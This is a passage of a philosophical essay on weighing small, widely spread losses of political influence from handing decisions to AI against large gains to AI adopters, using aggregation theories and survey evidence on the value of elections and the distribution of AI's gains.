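Not voting is weaker evidence than it looks that people care little about having a vote, since staying at home is sensible when one vote will almost certainly change nothing. People also have reason to keep powers they rarely use. Scanlon makes a similar point about security, which includes being able to count on protection before anything goes wrong.

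Surveys that make people choose between influence and other goods give better evidence. In *What Do People Want?* (2025), Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues had American online workers rate aspects of their lives from 0 to 100 and then choose between small changes, such as four more points on one aspect or five on another. They used 574,282 choices by 896 people to compare 126 aspects. Parents valued one more point for their children's health about 67 times as much as one more point on an average aspect. Global public goods and status ranked in the bottom tenth. Hebrew University's *Climbing Stairs or Supporting Democracy* (2025) opens with the example of someone deciding whether to give up the ability to climb a flight of stairs in exchange for knowing that their country is protecting democratic freedoms.

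Benjamin and colleagues measured how much people value small changes from what they already have. Someone who lives in a working democracy may care little about a slight improvement in it but care enormously about losing it. The survey is therefore more informative about small losses than about the end of democracy, as long as those losses don't lead to it.

Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2026) asked about the larger loss in *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World*, an online survey in eight countries with about 2,000 respondents in most of them. Respondents chose between pairs of imaginary societies that differed in features such as the respondent's own income, public safety and whether the government was freely elected. Free elections made people in Argentina, Mexico and the United States more than 25 percentage points more likely to choose a society, compared with at most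 10 points in China and India.

Adserà and colleagues also calculated how much extra income would make up for losing free elections. By their two estimates, the average American would need two or three times the US average income, while the average Chinese respondent would need a quarter or a third of China's average.

These prices don't translate directly into the strength of a claim. An extra dollar matters less to people with high incomes, so they need more money to make up for the same loss. A poor person's lower price therefore doesn't show that elections matter less to that person. Country of residence also accounted for over half of the explained variation in how much people valued elections, compared with about a quarter for income and safety. Some people may care less about elections because they have never had free ones.

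Nisbet and Mortenson asked Americans to choose between imaginary countries that differed in the rule of law, political equality, freedom of expression and economic well-being (Northwestern University, *financial interests trump democracy*, 2026). People generally preferred the more democratic country, but support for it dropped markedly when it came with economic disadvantage.

Many people would therefore sell some of their influence, and some would sell it cheaply. But the American figures suggest that losing even a small part of it may be worse than a headache. If free elections are worth twice the average income, and that income is $50,000 a year, a thousandth of their value is $100 a year. This assumes that each thousandth of a person's influence matters equally, which is doubtful if there are thresholds. In the trade the surveys describe, the person who gives up elections receives the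 extra income, but someone who loses influence because other people use AI may receive nothing.

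## Can losses of influence spread over billions outweigh large gains to adopters of AI?

Suppose that 100,000 companies and individuals want to hand a set of decisions over to AI. Each adopter would gain 50 on the scale used so far, where a death is 100 and paraplegia is 40. Each of the world's eight billion people would lose a little influence, a loss of 0.001 on the same scale, which is a tenth as bad as a one-day headache. A regulator can allow the handover or forbid it.

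The figures are only illustrative. None of the philosophers below wrote about this case, so the verdicts come from applying their rules to it.

| View | Adopters' side | Everyone else's side | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | 5 million | 8 million | Forbid |
| Full aggregation, with each loss halved | 5 million | 4 million | Allow |
| Strongest single claim | 50 | 0.001 | Allow |
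| Limited aggregation with a cut-off of one tenth | 5 million | 0, because no loss counts | Allow |
| Leximin | Ignored unless the worst-off person gains | The worst-off person's loss | Forbid |

A full aggregator forbids the handover if each loss is above 0.000625 and allows it if each is below. Nobody can measure influence precisely enough to tell whether a real loss is above or below that threshold.

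Under limited aggregation, each loss would have to be 5,000 times larger to count against a gain of 50. Adding more people makes no difference, so the adopters' claims prevail over those of eight billion people under the same rule by which Jones's claim prevails over those of a hundred million football viewers. Hart's and Steuwer's versions give the same result, because they differ from Voorhoeve's rule only when people on the same side have different things at stake.

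Leximin favors the many because the worst-off person in the world is probably not an adopter. The number of people who lose is irrelevant, since leximin would rule out the handover even if that person were the only one to lose anything.

### A lifetime of losses

The result changes if the same people lose influence repeatedly. One such handover every working day for forty years adds up to 10,000 handovers, and each person loses 10 in total. By the earlier figures, that is about half of all the influence a person has. A loss of 10 is large enough to count against a gain of 50, and eight billion such losses total 80 billion, which outweighs the adopters' 5 million.

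But this compares a lifetime of losses with the gains from a single day. If each handover benefits a different 100,000 adopters, then over a lifetime a billion people gain 50 each, or 50 billion in total. The many still win, but only by the original ratio of eight to five. If each daily loss is half as large, the lifetime loss is 5, which is just enough to count, and the adopters win by 50 billion to 40 billion. Once the losses count, a limited aggregator has the same measurement problem as a full aggregator.

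### Gains to people who are already comfortable

A gain of 50 is larger than the gain from avoiding paraplegia. On Voorhoeve's definition, a person's claim is weaker the better off they already are, so a comfortable person would need a very large improvement to have a claim that strong. Most adopters probably have much weaker claims.

With a fixed cut-off of one tenth, this makes surprisingly little difference. Each adopter's claim would have to fall to 0.01, the strength of a claim to avoid one headache, before the losses counted. If the gains were worth 0.02 each, they would total only 2,000 against losses of 8 million, yet the rule would still allow the handover, a verdict that is very hard to believe.

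However, the figure of one tenth is only an example. Voorhoeve's test of whether a loss is relevant is whether people may avoid it themselves rather than help someone with more at stake. A viewer who could end Jones's agony by missing fifteen minutes of football would have to do it. It is much less plausible that people must give up part of their say in how their country is run so that a comfortable stranger can become rich. If they may refuse, their losses are relevant on Voorhoeve's test, and together outweigh the adopters' gains by 8 million to 5 million.

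A defender of the adopters could reply that if becoming rich improved a life by 50, people would have a duty to make such a small sacrifice to let someone else become rich. But we are confident that they have no such duty, which suggests that becoming rich is worth far less than 50. The adopters' total gain would then be much smaller, which also favours the many. So the argument for protecting the adopters depends on applying a fixed ratio to gains that Voorhoeve's reasoning was not about.

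On the version of the fixed-threshold view that Liao and Lim prefer, the regulator may choose either option, because extra luxuries and a loss of 0.001 both fall below the threshold. But their list of basic goods includes control over the direction of one's own life. If a lifetime of handovers takes that control away from even one person, that person's claim outweighs any number of luxuries.

### Taking influence and withholding a gain

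So far, a loss and a missed gain of the same size have counted equally. Many people think it is worse to take something from a person than to fail to give them a benefit. Adopters who go ahead take influence from others, while a ban only stops the adopters from gaining.

Giving extra weight to losses helps the many under full aggregation, but not under limited aggregation with a fixed cut-off. Even if a loss counts ten times as much as a gain, each person's loss has a strength of only 0.01, far below the cut-off of 5. To help the many under limited aggregation, the distinction between losses and gains has to take the form of a separate right.

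A right against every loss of influence would forbid too much. Each citizen who turns eighteen slightly reduces everyone else's share of the vote, and a popular new newspaper takes attention from its rivals, but neither wrongs anyone. A more plausible right would protect people from losing influence to someone who doesn't have to answer to them. New voters join on equal terms, but the owner of an AI system that runs a large part of the economy might not. Such a right could make even small losses objectionable, but then the number of people who lose influence matters less than how the adopters gained control.

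A regulator who allows the handover doesn't take influence from anyone herself, but she lets others take it. If she has a duty to protect people's influence, that difference is unlikely to excuse her.

### When the gains reach badly off people

Adopters may also benefit people much worse off than themselves. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), AI is already speeding up medical screening in developing countries and giving farmers more accurate weather forecasts. Some of the cheap tools it describes work through text messages and basic phones.

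In the original case, the adopters' side is 3 million short under full aggregation, and saving 30,000 lives would make up the difference. Under limited aggregation, saving one life can be enough. Suppose each person loses 9 over a lifetime through a long series of handovers, and these losses outweigh the adopters' gains of 50. If the handovers would also save one patient whose cancer a doctor would have missed, the cut-off rises from 5 to 10, so the losses of eight billion people no longer count.

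This would give adopters an easy defence, since almost any large programme saves somebody. Mann's method of comparing options in pairs answers that defence. The regulator can usually allow AI to screen for cancer and forbid the other uses. The patient survives whether the regulator allows everything or only the screening, so she has no claim in that comparison. The adopters then have to justify the other handovers by their own gains. Her claim helps them only if the screening depends on the other uses, for example because profits from those uses pay for it.

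### The asymmetry between rejecting and accepting

On Scanlon's revised theory, only the reasons against rejecting a principle are added together, which might seem to put the eight billion people who lose influence at a disadvantage. Suppose Omar adopts AI and Nadia does not. Suppose also, for now, that the losses are relevant and that 50,000 of them balance one gain of 50.

Omar would like to reject a ban on the handover. The gains of all 100,000 adopters, including his own, balance the losses of five billion people. The other three billion people's reasons for the ban remain, so he has to accept it.

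Nadia wants to reject a principle that allows the handover, but she can cite only her own loss of 0.001. Rejecting it would deprive 100,000 people of large gains but preserve everyone else's influence. The losses of five billion other people balance all the gains, which leaves nothing to outweigh Nadia's own small reason, so she can reject the principle. If each loss were half as large, balancing the gains would take ten billion people, more than there are, and she could not reject it.

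The asymmetry therefore changes how Nadia has to argue, but not who wins. If the losses are irrelevant, however, Omar can reject the ban and Nadia can't reject the handover. The outcome depends on whether the losses are relevant. On Scanlon's view, even a loss as small as Nadia's could be, because the decision is about who should control shared institutions, and a person's say in those institutions has a great deal to do with that. A viewer's enjoyment, by contrast, has little to do with whether Jones should be in pain.

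Another of Scanlon's arguments helps Nadia. Parfit imagined that Grey could give White an organ, which would shorten Grey's life by a few years but lengthen White's by many more. Scanlon replies that if people could demand organs whenever they would benefit more, White couldn't count on keeping the organ, because the next person might need it more. Similarly, if people could take influence whenever they had more to gain from it, today's adopters might lose theirs to tomorrow's. This weakens Omar's reason to want such a principle, unless he expects to gain so much control that nobody could ever take it back.

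### A small chance of a grave loss

A loss of 0.001 could also be an average. Suppose each person has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 10, about half of their influence, and otherwise loses nothing. Among eight billion people, about 800,000 would suffer this loss, and the actual number would almost certainly be within 3,000 of that.

| Method | Adopters' side | Everyone else's side | Decision |
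|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante, limited aggregation | 5 million | 0, because each claim is only 0.001 | Allow |
| Ex ante, when nobody knows who will adopt | Average gain of 0.000625 per person | Average loss of 0.001 per person | Forbid |
| Ex post, one complaint at a time | 50 | 10 | Allow |
| Ex post, limited aggregation | 5 million | 8 million | Forbid |

A limited aggregator who judges each person's chances still sees only tiny claims. But if the aggregator judges the harm that people will actually suffer, there are 800,000 claims of 10, which are strong enough to count and together outweigh the gains.

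The second row applies if everyone has the same chance of becoming an adopter. Each person then has a 1 in 80,000 chance of gaining 50, and the risk outweighs that chance. Everyone therefore has reason to want a ban until they learn who the adopters are. At that point, the adopters change their minds. The same difficulty arose in Rüger's hostage case.

On Steuwer's view, it matters whether the losses are really random. If those who will lose the most are people who already have particular jobs or live in particular countries, their risk only reflects our ignorance of who they are, and their complaints keep their full strength. That seems a more realistic picture of AI than a lottery, and it favours a ban.

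The argument for the many is weaker if everyone shares a single risk. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that all eight billion people lose 10, and otherwise nobody loses anything. Defenders of the ex post method who discount complaints when there may be no victim would again reduce each claim to 0.001 and allow the handover. A collapse of human influence over governments might well affect everyone at once, so this could be the most dangerous version, even though the average loss is the same.

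### Who actually gains from AI?

Many people already use AI, though all these versions treat the adopters as a small group. IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's estimates, puts the share of the world's working-age people who use AI at 18.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. That is about a billion people, excluding children and pensioners. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) puts the share at 17.8 per cent in the first quarter.

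Most users seem to gain something, though not equally. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a random sum between $1 and $500. They estimate that the average user would want $124.50 but the median user only about $11. Valuations varied little with income. They put the annual value to all American users at $172 billion, many times what consumers worldwide pay for such tools. Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, raises the figure to $183 billion for July 2026 and suggests that a small number of users benefit far more than the rest.

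When the same person gains and loses, we can subtract the loss from the gain before comparing people's claims. The median user's gain is about $137 a year. If free elections are worth $100,000 a year to an American, a rough estimate from Adserà's survey, losing 0.14 per cent of that value would cancel the gain. For the average user, the figure is 1.5 per cent. These numbers come from different surveys and are very approximate, but they show that a fairly small loss of influence could leave an ordinary user worse off.

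The survey question also asks only about giving up AI while everyone else keeps it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) found that such questions can be misleading for social media. In their experiments with college students, TikTok and Instagram appeared to make users better off by the usual measure, but the result reversed once they counted how a popular platform can make non-users worse off. According to The Hamilton Project's *Product market traps in social media* (2026), many students used platforms that they wished did not exist.

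Those experiments didn't cover AI, but influence could create a similar trap. Suppose a billion users each gain 5 from AI, but their combined use makes everyone lose influence worth 10. Each user is 5 worse off than if nobody used it. But a user who stops alone gives up 5 and recovers only about a hundred-millionth of a unit, so everyone keeps using it. A common limit would make everybody better off, so the interests of the many and the few don't conflict here, and the limit would be justified on every view in the first table.

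The trap has a weaker hold on people who gain more from AI, and the largest gains seem to go to people and firms that are already doing well. Imas, in *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, points out that when people choose for themselves, those with more skill and higher incomes use AI more. AEI's *Who Benefits from AI?* reports Census Bureau figures in which 53 per cent of American users who earn over $150,000 say that AI makes them more productive, compared with 30 per cent of those who earn under $25,000. Experiments on AI at work often find that less experienced workers gain more, but in these experiments everyone gets the tool. Leigh (2026), in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, describes a study in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-support staff by 15 per cent on average and by about 30 per cent among the less experienced.

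Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, find a similar pattern across countries. They matched conversations with the AI model Claude to occupations, using about a million conversations from each of five periods, and estimated that AI saves working time worth $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4 per cent of GDP in 86 countries. Their index of concentration is 0 when use is spread evenly across high-paid and low-paid occupations, and rises as use shifts towards high-paid ones. It is 0.49 in the United States and 0.98 in Tanzania, where fewer than one worker in twenty is a professional. The index fell in 53 of 110 countries between November 2025 and February 2026, so the gains may be spreading.

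Fan and Nguyen leave open whether workers or their employers get the savings. Leigh expects the owners of capital to gain most, partly because a handful of companies own the leading models. Gains are uneven among companies too. Caixin Global's *AI Boom Raises Fears of Uneven Economic Gains* (2026) reports a survey by the consultancy PwC of more than 1,200 companies, in which a fifth had nearly three-quarters of the economic value.

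Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI, such as electricity or an internet connection. They can still gain indirectly. *AI meets trade*, an OECD working paper, projects that AI will raise the growth of real income per person by 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points a year, depending on the country. Over ten years, that would leave incomes between about 1 and 10 per cent higher than they would otherwise be. The paper also finds that countries slow to adopt AI can benefit from cheaper imports. SUERF's *Global trade linkages and the cross-country distribution of the gains from AI*, a summary of the research, adds that trade can help local firms learn from foreign adopters, though foreign competition may hurt them.

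The evidence therefore suggests a few very large winners who are already comfortable, about a billion users with mostly modest gains, and several billion people with small indirect gains or none, rather than 100,000 winners and eight billion losers. This weakens the case for protecting the adopters, because those who gain most have less urgent claims than the size of their gains suggests. But many of the people who lose influence also get something back, which weakens the case against the adopters.

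### Can money make up for lost influence?

If adopters could fully compensate everyone else, nobody would have a complaint left, and the dispute over adding up claims would no longer matter. This could be possible even in the original case, where the gains total 5 million and the losses 8 million, because money does more good for poor people. If money is worth ten times as much to the recipients as to the adopters, a fifth of the adopters' gains would provide benefits of 10 million.

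Whether such payments would be enough depends on what people have lost. Kulveit and colleagues describe a relative disempowerment in which people might stay wealthy through investments or a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) while markets respond less and less to what they want. Kulveit and colleagues would count this as an enormous loss even if nobody's quality of life fell.

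One problem is that a single payment can make up for an injury like Jeb's, but a basic income has to arrive every month. People who have lost their influence can't do much if the government or the companies that fund it decide to stop.

A fair price is also hard to set. The survey by Adserà and colleagues suggests that paying people what they ask would give the least to those who are poor or have never had a vote. Payment also may not restore the equal standing that Kolodny has in mind, because a woman who can't vote is still the political inferior of the men who can, even if they pay her every month.

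A reliable payment could be worth far more than 0.001 of influence to somebody who can't afford medical treatment, and refusing it on that person's behalf would be patronising. But money makes up for lost income better than it makes up for lost control. LPE Project's *Beyond Redistribution* objects that compensating the losers from automation leaves executives with the power to decide what to automate, as when shops use self-checkout machines to shift work onto customers.

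Another approach is to give influence back. *The blind spot in AI distribution debates*, a forum post, suggests that people may need access to AI and computing power of their own as well as an income. Brookings' *AI's economic peril to democracy* recommends stronger unions, a say for workers in how employers use technology, and election reforms. These measures would reduce the losses directly, though they might also reduce adopters' gains. In the original case, a full aggregator would allow the handover if half of each person's loss were restored and the adopters' gains fell by less than a fifth as a result.
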